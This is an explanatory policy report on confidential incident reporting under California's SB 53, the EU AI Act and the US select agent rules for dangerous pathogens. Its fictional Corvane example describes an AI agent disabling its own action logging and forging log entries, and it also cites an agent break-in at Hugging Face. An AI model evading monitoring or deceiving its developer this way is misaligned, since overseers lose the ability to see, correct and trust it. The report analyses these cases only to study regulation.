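# Confidential incident reporting in frontier AI laws and the select agent rules for dangerous pathogens

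## What does it mean to keep an incident report confidential?

In confidential incident reporting, an organisation tells a government office about a failure, and the office keeps some or all of the report from the public. Aviation regulators have used versions of it for decades. California and the European Union now apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models.

A regulator can act only on the failures it knows about, and a company that expects its report to be published has a reason to leave out details. But if reports are kept secret, the public cannot judge whether the regulator acts on them. Both concerns have been raised in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how the state should carry out its AI law, lists getting enough information on serious incidents to the government as a remaining task. In *Whistleblower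 Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI is concerned that the reports go to an office that might not make them public and has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

American laboratories have worked under such a system since the early 2000s. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin, such as the Ebola virus, on the US government's list of those that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. A laboratory that holds one registers with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run jointly, and must notify the programme of any theft, loss or release. A release includes an occupational exposure as well as an escape from primary containment, which is the cabinet or sealed equipment immediately around the agent.

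California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model above a set threshold of computing power. They must report a short list of grave failures, called critical safety incidents, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers and members of the public submit reports through a confidential portal that Cal OES runs from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads to one of the harms listed in the Act.

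### What a records request can reach

Once a government agency has a report, anyone can request it under the relevant public-records law. The agency can keep a promise of confidentiality only if an exception in that law covers the report.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, governs public requests for the pathogen programme's records. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview for Congress, explains that anyone may write to a federal agency to request records, as long as they reasonably describe them (Sheffner, 2020). The agency has twenty working days to decide whether to comply, and ten more in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester must appeal within the agency before suing in federal court, where a judge may order the agency to release records it wrongly withheld. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can generally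 sue without appealing first. Nine exemptions limit the right to records, including exemptions for classified national security matters, confidential commercial information and certain law enforcement records. An agency may sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists, if answering would itself cause the harm that an exemption is meant to prevent.

FOIA does not apply to the states, so requests to Cal OES fall under the California Public Records Act. The office has ten days to decide whether it holds records it must disclose, and can sometimes extend that by up to fourteen days. The Act provides no internal appeal, so a requester who is refused must go to a state court, and an agency that loses there pays the requester's legal fees. On its *Public Records Act Request* page, Cal OES reserves a reasonable time to find records and redact exempt material, and directs people who want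 to know about hazardous material spills to a searchable public database. Since Cal OES already makes information about one class of industrial incident public, treating AI incidents differently needs a reason.

The EU's counterpart, Regulation 1049/2001, gives EU citizens and any person or company based in a member state a right of access to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, including documents that outsiders sent in. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the right extends to its files. The Commission has fifteen working days to answer, and can take fifteen more in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, the applicant can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

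### Permission to withhold and a ban on disclosure

Officials often describe a document as "exempt" whether the law allows them to withhold it or requires them to. As Sheffner explains, FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. An agency head who thinks the public should see an exempt document can usually release it, and since 2016 an agency must also reasonably foresee harm from disclosure to rely on most exemptions. When an exemption is permissive, a journalist can therefore still try to persuade the agency to release the document.

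A statute can take away an agency's discretion to disclose a report. FOIA's Exemption 3 incorporates secrecy rules from other federal laws, and the *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* divides the qualifying laws into those that leave the agency no discretion and those that set criteria for withholding. The select agent statute, titled *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* in the U.S. Code, prohibits the agencies it names from disclosing under FOIA any notification of a release, theft or loss. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2025) lists it based on a 2019 appeals court decision, *Civil Beat Law Center v. CDC*. Only Congress can relax such a rule, so officials cannot waive it even if a particular accident seems harmless to discuss.

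However, the prohibition on disclosure does not authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, and ordinary FOIA rules still apply to summary and statistical information about registered laboratories and inspections.

SB 53 allows Cal OES to withhold incident reports from the public but does not expressly forbid it to publish them on its own initiative. CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet, reported that the state cannot provide the contents of the reports in response to public records requests. But in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the reports "are exempt from the California Public Records Act", and California courts ordinarily read exemptions from the Act as allowing agencies to withhold records, not requiring them to. Cal OES probably would not publish a report anyway, because the law requires it to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before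 passing reports even to other parts of government.

Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

### Five protections and one invented report

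Confidentiality can mean more than secrecy from records requests. Suppose a fictional developer, Corvane, sends a state office the following account. On 4 March, an AI agent that Corvane uses for its own research turned off the logging of its actions and wrote false entries to cover the gap. An engineer, Dana Ruiz, noticed nine hours later. Corvane had known since January that its agents could access the logging settings but had put off fixing the problem.

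A public-records exemption keeps this account from a reporter who files a records request, but it does little else. Officials can still read and share it, and Corvane can publish it. The exemption does not by itself stop a prosecutor from quoting the account in court, or someone suing Corvane from demanding the company's own copy in pretrial discovery. Similarly, the secrecy clause in the select agent statute expressly gives no authority to withhold information from a person entitled to it under another federal law.

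A need-to-know rule limits who within the government can read a report. Under such a rule, Corvane's account goes only to the few people who assess AI incidents, and a colleague who plans for wildfires cannot open it. This is meant to reduce leaks and thefts from the government's own files. SB 53 has a rule of this type for reports about a developer's internal use of its models. Without one, many people can still read a document that is closed to the public. For example, HHS, the US health department, permits the disclosure of one set of select agent records to contractors, to health departments dealing with outbreaks, and to other agencies that vet people for access.

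Removing the employee's name, Dana Ruiz, from a report protects her from blame and deprives the regulator of almost no useful information. The company's name, Corvane, can be withheld only from people who read the report after the regulator, because a regulator cannot enforce a reporting duty against a company it cannot identify. Even then, a competitor might guess the company from a sentence about the agent's behavior, since very few companies train models on this scale. SB 53 provides for anonymity mainly at an earlier stage, by requiring large developers to run an internal channel through which employees who handle these risks can raise concerns without giving their names.

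Use protection, a limit on how a report may be used against whoever made it, would affect what Corvane writes more than any other protection. Without it, the sentence about January is an admission. SB 53 sets no such limit for companies. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own published safety framework, and the law does not bar the use of the company's incident report in that case. A careful lawyer would therefore suggest ending the account with Ruiz's discovery. By contrast, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, a 2014 EU aviation regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and mandatory removal of identifying details. The paper proposes something similar for the AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026)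 describes a fuller version of the proposal from the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who would separate reporting from liability and set up independent bodies to investigate.

The last kind of confidentiality is publication only in aggregate. At the end of the year, Corvane's account becomes a line such as "incidents involving internal use: 1". That line omits the names, the information another developer could have used to check its own logging settings, and the delay since January, which a voter or legislator might most want to know about. Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a report of this type every year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Agency Reports entry for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that published reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each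 to hold a sufficient number of incidents. With so few developers, those categories could have to be very broad.

A law can grant any of these protections without the others. Under SB 53 as it stands, Corvane's report would be fairly well protected from newspapers, but nothing in the law would stop the Attorney General from using it against the company.

### Duty or choice, accident or theft

Whether that combination makes sense depends partly on whether Corvane had to report at all, since a company that reports voluntarily could choose to stay silent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) names fear of a reputation for building unsafe agents as a reason companies may not report, and suggests that confidential systems like aviation's could reduce this reluctance. California already protects some voluntarily submitted information. A rule that Counsel Stack reproduces as *California § 7929.205*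 (2026) deals separately with critical infrastructure information that Cal OES receives without using legal power to compel it.

When the law requires companies to report incidents, staying silent is a violation, so the argument that confidentiality is needed to get any reports at all is much weaker. The remaining argument is that confidentiality makes the reports better. SB 53 requires little more than a date, a reason why the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, so Corvane could comply without mentioning January. A federal appeals court drew much the same distinction in 1992 in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a case about safety reports that a nuclear industry body had voluntarily given to the regulator. The court reasoned that the government's interest in confidentiality is to keep receiving information when companies volunteer it, and to keep that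 information reliable when the government compels it.

Whether a report is mandatory or voluntary also depends on how the law defines an incident. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Any report under SB 53 of an event below that threshold is voluntary, and the records exemption may not cover it, because the exemption is for reports of critical safety incidents.

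The case for secrecy also depends on the cause of the incident. When somebody steals a vial of a dangerous pathogen, publicity can warn the thief, reveal which laboratory has weak locks and hamper the police. The select agent statute therefore requires laboratories to report thefts and losses to law enforcement as well as to the programme. When a technician catches an infection through a torn glove, there is no culprit to warn, neighbours have a strong claim to know, and other laboratories can learn from the details. The statute nonetheless bars disclosure of both kinds of notice in the same clause. One reason to do so is that even an accident notice can show a would-be thief which pathogen is kept where, but removing the location and the agent's name would remove much of that risk.

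California's Legislature also gave a security reason. It formally found that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and the finding does not mention candour. The two situations are also harder to separate for AI than in a laboratory. Corvane's incident was an accident from the company's point of view, but a full description of how the agent reached the logging settings could help an intruder do the same elsewhere. That danger shrinks once Corvane and other developers have repaired the flaw, much as the need to protect a theft investigation ends with the investigation. Neither SB 53 nor the select agent statute sets an end date for the secrecy.

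## What must pathogen laboratories report, and what may the public see?

The select agent rules began as a control on shipping. Under the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, the US health department regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens, and from April 1997 laboratories that sent or received them had to register. A laboratory that stored anthrax but never shipped it did not have to tell the government. Even registered laboratories did not have to report a theft, loss or escape. The department was underfunded and had inspected only 20 percent of registered facilities since 1997, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* (2002), the conference report on the law that replaced this scheme.

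In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. The government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which became law on 12 June 2002, was meant to create one. With few exceptions, anyone who possessed one of the 36 agents then on the select agent list had to notify the Department of Health and Human Services within 90 days. The department had to build a national database detailed enough for officials to trace a pathogen used in an attack to its source. Staff who wanted access to the agents had to pass a check against criminal, immigration and national security databases. The Act also created the duty to report thefts, losses and releases, and it gave the agriculture department similar powers over pathogens that threaten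 animals and plants.

Congress explained very little about the secrecy that came with these duties. The conference report describes the FOIA exemption in the House bill as covering site-specific or identifying information about registered laboratories, their agents and their security. It gives no reason for the exemption, though the likely one is to keep thieves from learning which laboratories hold which agents. The conferees did not argue, in explaining the provision, that laboratories would report more fully if their reports stayed secret. Anyone who cites the select agent law as a precedent for using confidentiality to encourage candour is therefore relying on a purpose that the conferees did not state.

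Congress also backdated the ban on disclosure to April 1996, which closed the shipping records that laboratories had filed under the old law.

### From a spill to a Form 3

Suppose a technician at a state university drops a flask of the bacterium that causes tularemia while carrying it from a safety cabinet to an incubator. The university must report the spill immediately, even if the room is sealed, the technician is wearing a respirator, and nobody falls ill.

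The spill is a release as defined on the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page, because the culture is outside the cabinet, its primary containment. The 2002 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires reports only of releases outside a facility's "biocontainment area", on criteria that the health secretary sets. A spill on the floor of a sealed laboratory has not left that area. The regulators chose the cabinet as the boundary instead, so they hear about accidents while the rest of the containment still works.

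The threshold for reporting a theft or loss is similarly low. Section 73.19 of the federal health regulations, *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, requires a laboratory to give notice as soon as it discovers that an agent is missing. It must report even if it later recovers the vial or learns who took it. That makes sense for a security rule because someone could have taken a sample of a living culture to grow more while the vial was missing, and the recovered vial would not show it.

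The university first reports the broken flask by telephone, fax or email to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the health department's half of the programme. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs the agriculture department's half. If the flask had been stolen or lost, the university would also have to call law enforcement immediately. Its own incident response plan may require it to tell a public health agency as well. The university must send Form 3, the programme's written report, within seven days. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, describes these steps and notes that a laboratory should take them even when it is unsure whether a theft, loss or release happened.

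The first notice is mostly a list of facts. The agriculture department's rule on plant pathogens, under the same title in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out what a notice of release must contain:

- the agent and strain, with an estimate of the quantity released
- when the release happened and how long it lasted
- the building and room
- how many people at the laboratory it may have exposed
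- what the laboratory did in response, and what hazards the release poses

The listed items don't require a laboratory to report why the flask fell, or whether staff had complained for months about the distance between the cabinet and the incubator. A laboratory could complete every item and still leave out the most useful fact about the accident, much as Corvane could leave what happened in January out of its report to Cal OES. Unlike Cal OES, CDC can send inspectors to ask about what a report omits.

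After receiving the notice, the health secretary must judge whether the release threatens public health or safety. If it does, the secretary must tell state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public. This duty is separate from FOIA, so residents near the university could learn of a dangerous release from an official warning while the notice itself stayed confidential. If the secretary finds no threat, as seems likely for a spill in a sealed room, the Act requires no warning.

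### The disclosure bar, clause by clause

A reporter who hears a rumour about the flask might file a FOIA request for all of CDC's records on it. The 2002 Act forbids certain federal agencies to disclose five kinds of record under FOIA, and how much of each record they must withhold depends on the clause that covers it.

| Clause | Record | What the agency must withhold | Must it first find a danger to the public? |
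|---|---|---|---|
| A | Registration and transfer papers | The whole document, and any information drawn from it that ties an agent to a particular laboratory or reveals a laboratory's identity or location | No |
| B | The national database and other compilations of the same data | The database, and other compilations to the extent that they reveal site-specific details | No |
| C | Any record that describes security | The portions on the safeguards at a particular site or for a particular transfer | No |
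| D | Notices of theft, loss or release | The whole notice | No |
| E | Inspection reports and evaluations | The portions that identify a laboratory, its location or the agents it holds | Yes |

Clause D is the least selective of the five. FOIA normally requires an agency to redact the exempt parts of a record and release the rest, and clauses C and E follow that pattern by protecting only portions. Clause D bars the release of "any notification", so CDC cannot give the reporter a copy of the notice with the university's name and the room number removed.

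If CDC inspects the university after the spill, however, its inspectors may describe the same broken flask in their report. Under the inspection clause, clause E, CDC may withhold the identifying portions only if it determines that releasing them would endanger public health or safety. The remainder is subject to FOIA's ordinary exemptions. A reporter could therefore get a fair description of an accident from the inspectors and none from the laboratory, although the inspectors' account is likely to be more critical. That result is hard to defend on security grounds, since blacking out names is enough for the inspection report.

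The secrecy in Clause D covers notices that laboratories submit under the programme's regulations. When the regulators extended the reporting duty to minor spills and exposures, they automatically extended the secrecy to those notices too, which Congress may not have foreseen. The lower reporting threshold therefore gave the government more information without giving the public any more access.

The Act binds the departments of health, justice, agriculture and transportation. It also binds any federal agency that receives the protected information from one of them, is registered to hold select agents, or has a component that is registered to hold them. An agency that funds select agent work is bound if a laboratory gives it the information. The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* page reproduced the agricultural version of the ban as the registry's own disclosure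 policy.

The ban applies only to the federal government. The university in the example is a state body, so a reporter can ask it for its own copy of Form 3 under the state's public-records law, which may or may not exempt the form. In 2007, an activist group used a state records request to expose an unreported infection at Texas A&M University. A private company that runs a laboratory has no comparable duty to answer records requests.

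Congress sees more than the public does. The original Act required only an annual report on the number and nature of the notices. Since December 2022, an amendment has also required the report to describe what the health secretary did about the incidents, including any corrective action plans, and any gaps in how consistently laboratories follow safety practices. The secretary must notify two congressional committees within 72 hours of receiving a report of a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory. The notification names the facility and describes the circumstances, and an update must follow within 14 days. Neither deadline applies to accidents at universities or companies, so legislators may first learn of the broken flask from an annual summary of many incidents, which may not name the university.

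The 2022 amendment also changed the purpose of the security rules. The 2002 text required regulators to match security to the risk from each agent, with terrorism as the only example of that risk. The current text also mentions release, theft and loss, and laboratories must train their staff in when to notify the programme. Congress thus recognised accidents as a separate risk, but it did not change the disclosure bar, which it had written after a bioterrorist attack.

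### Finding failures that nobody reports

Secrecy would be easier to abuse if the government depended on laboratories to confess. It has several other ways to find out.

The health secretary can inspect any registered laboratory for compliance, even if no incident has been reported. Inspectors can arrive unannounced and copy records. They can check record-keeping, training, incident response and access to the agents, each of which has its own section in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017). An inspector who compares an inventory with the contents of a freezer can discover a loss that the laboratory missed or hid. Inspections are less likely to reveal small exposures, because a spill that staff cleaned up quickly leaves much less evidence than a missing vial.

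Hospitals provide another check. The Act exempts clinical laboratories from registration when they find a select agent in a patient's sample, but only if they report the finding to the programme and then transfer or destroy the agent. If the technician developed tularemia and a hospital identified the bacterium, the programme would learn of the infection even if the university had not reported it. This works only if the person becomes ill and a doctor orders the right test, but it is valuable because the hospital has no reason to protect the university.

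Under the Act, a laboratory that breaks the regulations faces a civil penalty of up to $500,000, and an individual faces up to $250,000, before adjustments for inflation. Failing to report is itself a violation. The programme can also suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration. This is probably the greater threat for many laboratories, because they cannot lawfully work with the agents without it. In 2002, the conferees stressed that they expected the agriculture department's rules to allow suspension and revocation when a laboratory failed to stay safe and secure.

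These powers also apply to laboratories that report promptly, and the Act contains no use protection. The university's lawyers would know that journalists cannot see its Form 3, but that the officials who can fine it or close its laboratory can read all of it. If laboratories do report candidly, fear of being caught concealing an incident may explain this just as well as confidentiality does. The two effects are hard to separate because every laboratory in the programme is subject to both the penalties and the confidentiality rules.

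### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Outside the select agent programme, American laboratories face few safety rules with legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the United States has no overarching federal biosafety law and describes the programme as a partial exception. The government mostly regulates through the conditions it attaches to research grants, and it has used those conditions to make the changes of the past two years.

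On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It mainly targeted dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, among other things. The order told agencies to stop funding such work in countries of concern and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy, due within 120 days, was ready. It also called for a public source of information about these research programmes, as long as publication did not compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

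The U.S. government issued its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to a new independent review body. If a funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must halt it and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, gives mid-November as the implementation date. It also reports a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the policy's broad definitions would impede the country's response to outbreaks.

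The policy changes almost nothing about accident reporting. Its 24-hour notice requirement concerns what an experiment might create, so a dropped flask does not trigger it. The policy expressly leaves the select agent regulations unchanged, and an executive policy could not have lifted the disclosure bar anyway. Its openness provisions are also modest. The review body will publish an annual report on its recommendations, omitting information that might compromise security or confidential business interests. Institutions must tell their main federal funder about risky research they do with other money, and the agencies will treat that information as proprietary where appropriate.

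A proposal from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, would change far more. NIH already requires the institutions it supports to report significant accidents involving genetically modified organisms and other engineered genetic material. Anyone can obtain those reports through FOIA, as NIH (2026) notes in its summary of the planned changes. If the tularemia strain in the broken flask was genetically modified and NIH supported the university, the spill could lead to reports to both CDC and NIH. The public could use FOIA to obtain the NIH report, perhaps with some identifying details removed, but not the Form 3 at CDC. The 2002 Act binds NIH as part of the health department, but clause D covers only notices that laboratories submit under the select agent rules.

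NIH published the draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August and opened it to comments until 19 October. The draft would extend NIH's oversight from genetic engineering to laboratory research with biohazards generally, including natural pathogens that cause human disease. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. Serious incidents include any suspected laboratory-acquired infection, any escape that could put the community at risk, and any incident in the two highest of the four levels of laboratory containment. After NIH replies, the institution would post the report and the reply on its own website for at least five years. Institutions would also post reports of lesser incidents that never go to NIH. They could make permitted redactions. In its *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026), NIH asks them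 to use lay language as far as possible so that the public can follow.

The draft reserves confidentiality for near misses and procedural problems. Institutions could report these voluntarily to a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, which would remove the identities of people and institutions. NIH could not use the reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had led to an infection or a release into the environment. The select agent system does nearly the reverse, keeping every notice secret, however serious the accident, and offering no protection from penalties. NIH evidently thinks that institutions will disclose more about small failures if they cannot be punished for doing so, and that they can be required to report serious ones publicly.

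How NIH's draft policy would apply to select agents is uncertain. The disclosure bar binds only federal agencies, so it would not stop a university from posting its own report. However, one clause of the draft allows research that another federal agency regulates to proceed under that agency's oversight. A university could argue that CDC regulates its tularemia work and that the posting rule therefore does not apply. Unless NIH clarifies this in the final policy, accidents with the most dangerous pathogens could remain the hardest for the public to learn about.

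## What does California's SB 53 require and conceal?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require a company to tell the state that hackers have copied its most capable AI model unless the theft injures somebody or leads to enormous damage. By comparison, a laboratory must report a missing vial of anthrax even if it finds the vial an hour later. Many AI failures therefore stay hidden before any secrecy rule applies, because companies never have to report them.

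### Which companies and which failures

The Act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Because the duties begin with the training run, they also cover models that a company uses internally and has never released.

A frontier developer is "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, although CalMatters wrote that the law targets only companies above that line. But the Attorney General can seek a penalty only from a large developer, so the Act sets no fine for a well-funded start-up with little revenue that fails to report.

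The definition of a critical safety incident depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

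A developer must report four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

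Theft of weights and loss of control count as incidents only if somebody is hurt. A catastrophe could count on financial damage alone, but on the natural reading the damage must exceed $1 billion. If an unsupervised AI agent attacked a bank, cost it $900 million and injured nobody, the attack would probably not count. A fall in the bank's share price would not count towards the $1 billion.

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that is reportable without any harm, so most of the law's value as an early warning depends on that category. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that its criteria are hard to satisfy. For example, the agent at Corvane, the fictional developer, deceived the company's monitoring by turning off its own logging and writing false entries, and nobody was running a test for that behaviour. But the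 deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Corvane's lawyers could say that the agent was only clearing an obstacle to a routine task, and that nothing about the episode pointed towards mass casualties. They might be right, but somebody would have to investigate what the agent did during those nine hours to find out.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to determine how serious an event was before it has any duty to report, when the report is supposed to supply the information needed to judge that. They would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even without harm. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory already has to report a spill before officials judge the danger.

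California has no easy way to fix SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the Act was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Act also does not expressly let Cal OES widen the definition of a critical safety incident by regulation.

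### Fifteen days and a short statement

Suppose Dana Ruiz, the Corvane engineer, finds the false log entries on the evening of 4 March, and Corvane accepts that the incident qualifies. Corvane has until 19 March, 15 days after discovery, to report it to Cal OES. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority can be the police or another public safety agency, so the warning does not have to go to Cal OES.

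The report need only give the date, a short account of what happened and why it qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Act does not require the company to explain the cause or what it has done to prevent a repeat. If Corvane learns more later, it may file an amended report but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena list the kind of questions that such a report can leave unanswered: how the company detected the failure, how long that took, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. Corvane had known about the problem since January, but its report could omit this.

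The Act prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition probably covers incident reports, so Corvane could not safely write that the agent's access to the logging settings came as a surprise. It could still omit what happened in January, as long as the omission did not make the rest of the report misleading.

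Cal OES must review every report from a developer, but the Act gives it no power to inspect the company or demand its logs. The Attorney General enforces the reporting duty by suing for a penalty that depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to the penalty. A company that feared a scandal more than a fine would have little financial reason to report a failure that nobody else knew about.

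### Who may read a report

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, and employee reports under the whistleblower rules. The exemption covers all of each document, whatever it contains.

The Legislature used a narrower method elsewhere in the same Act. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Under the same rule, Corvane's incident report would omit how the agent reached the logging settings but still disclose the date, the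 nine-hour delay and the fact of the deception.

Reports from members of the public appear to be secret too. The exemption's text covers any report of a critical safety incident submitted under the section, which sets up a channel for the public as well as for developers, although CalMatters described the exemption as covering reports by companies or their employees. The confidential Cal OES portal also serves both groups. An outside researcher who reported Corvane's agent would lose little, because the Act doesn't stop the researcher from publishing the same account. But a journalist could not obtain the researcher's report from the state to compare it with Corvane's public statements.

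Separately, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Officials could learn of a danger from these summaries before an incident happens. But the summaries depend on what the company chose to assess, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less rigorously if reporting follows only from a risk assessment with no minimum standard.

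The Act's need-to-know rule appears next to the rule on quarterly summaries, but it covers "any reports related to internal use", which is broad enough to include an incident report like Corvane's.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the Act never requires them to. Before sharing, they must weigh the commercial and security risks. The Act doesn't include the summaries of internal use among the documents they may share. This omission is odd because those summaries describe the most capable models, and federal security agencies would have the most use for them.

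A report may be less protected once it leaves Cal OES. State law cannot create an exemption from FOIA, and SB 53 does not make a federal agency promise confidentiality before it receives a report. If someone requested Corvane's report from a federal agency, the agency could withhold it only under one of FOIA's own exemptions, perhaps the one for confidential commercial information. The select agent statute's confidentiality rule, by contrast, binds many of the federal agencies that receive a laboratory's notice. California's Legislature is also subject to its own open-records law, which SB 53 does not mention, though that law has exemptions too. The public cannot depend on either route to get a report, but both give a cautious official another reason not to share one.

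State security staff also rely on companies whose incident reports Cal OES receives in confidence. In CalMatters' transcript of an August 2026 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told legislators that the state's security operations centre had found 40 vulnerabilities using Anthropic's models. She also said that Governor Newsom had that day announced an AI cyber defence group inside the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The Center also houses the Cal OES portal for incident reports. This arrangement may give the Center useful expertise, but it also means the state uses products from companies it may need to question, and outsiders cannot see how it handles those companies' reports.

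### The first annual report

From January 2027, Cal OES must send an annual aggregate report to the Legislature and the Governor, but the Act does not expressly require it to publish the report. The report is not among the exempt documents, so anyone could at least request it. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

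The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office must review developers' submissions but can choose whether to review those from the public. If it did not review the outside researcher's tip and Corvane filed nothing, the incident would not appear in the total.

Few early signs indicate what the first report will contain. The Cal OES portal page gives no figures, and its guidance mostly repeats the statute. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee that oversees the law, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The Act allows Cal OES to send incident reports to the Legislature, so either the office had received few or no reports, or it had not shared enough for her to tell whether companies were complying.

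A count of zero in January would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the models behaved well, or that they misbehaved in ways that fell below the threshold, as Cal OES concluded about the break-in at Hugging Face. It could also mean that companies hid qualifying incidents. The Act does not require figures on reports that fell below the threshold or on cases that Cal OES questioned, though both would help separate these explanations.

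### Employees as a second source

Employees might tell the state what a company's report leaves out. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to prevent or punish disclosures by a "covered employee" to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law protects a disclosure if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

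This protects Dana Ruiz only if she is a covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If she works on Corvane's safety team, the protection is strong. Once she showed that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, Corvane would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court could order temporary relief while the case continued, and could order Corvane to pay her legal fees if she won.

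If Ruiz is an ordinary engineer who happened to open the log file, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law protects people who report suspected legal violations to government agencies, so it would help her if Corvane had unlawfully failed to report the incident. If the incident fell below the reporting threshold, she might have no violation to disclose. The narrow definition of an incident would then have reduced both her protection and the information the state receives. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the limits on eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

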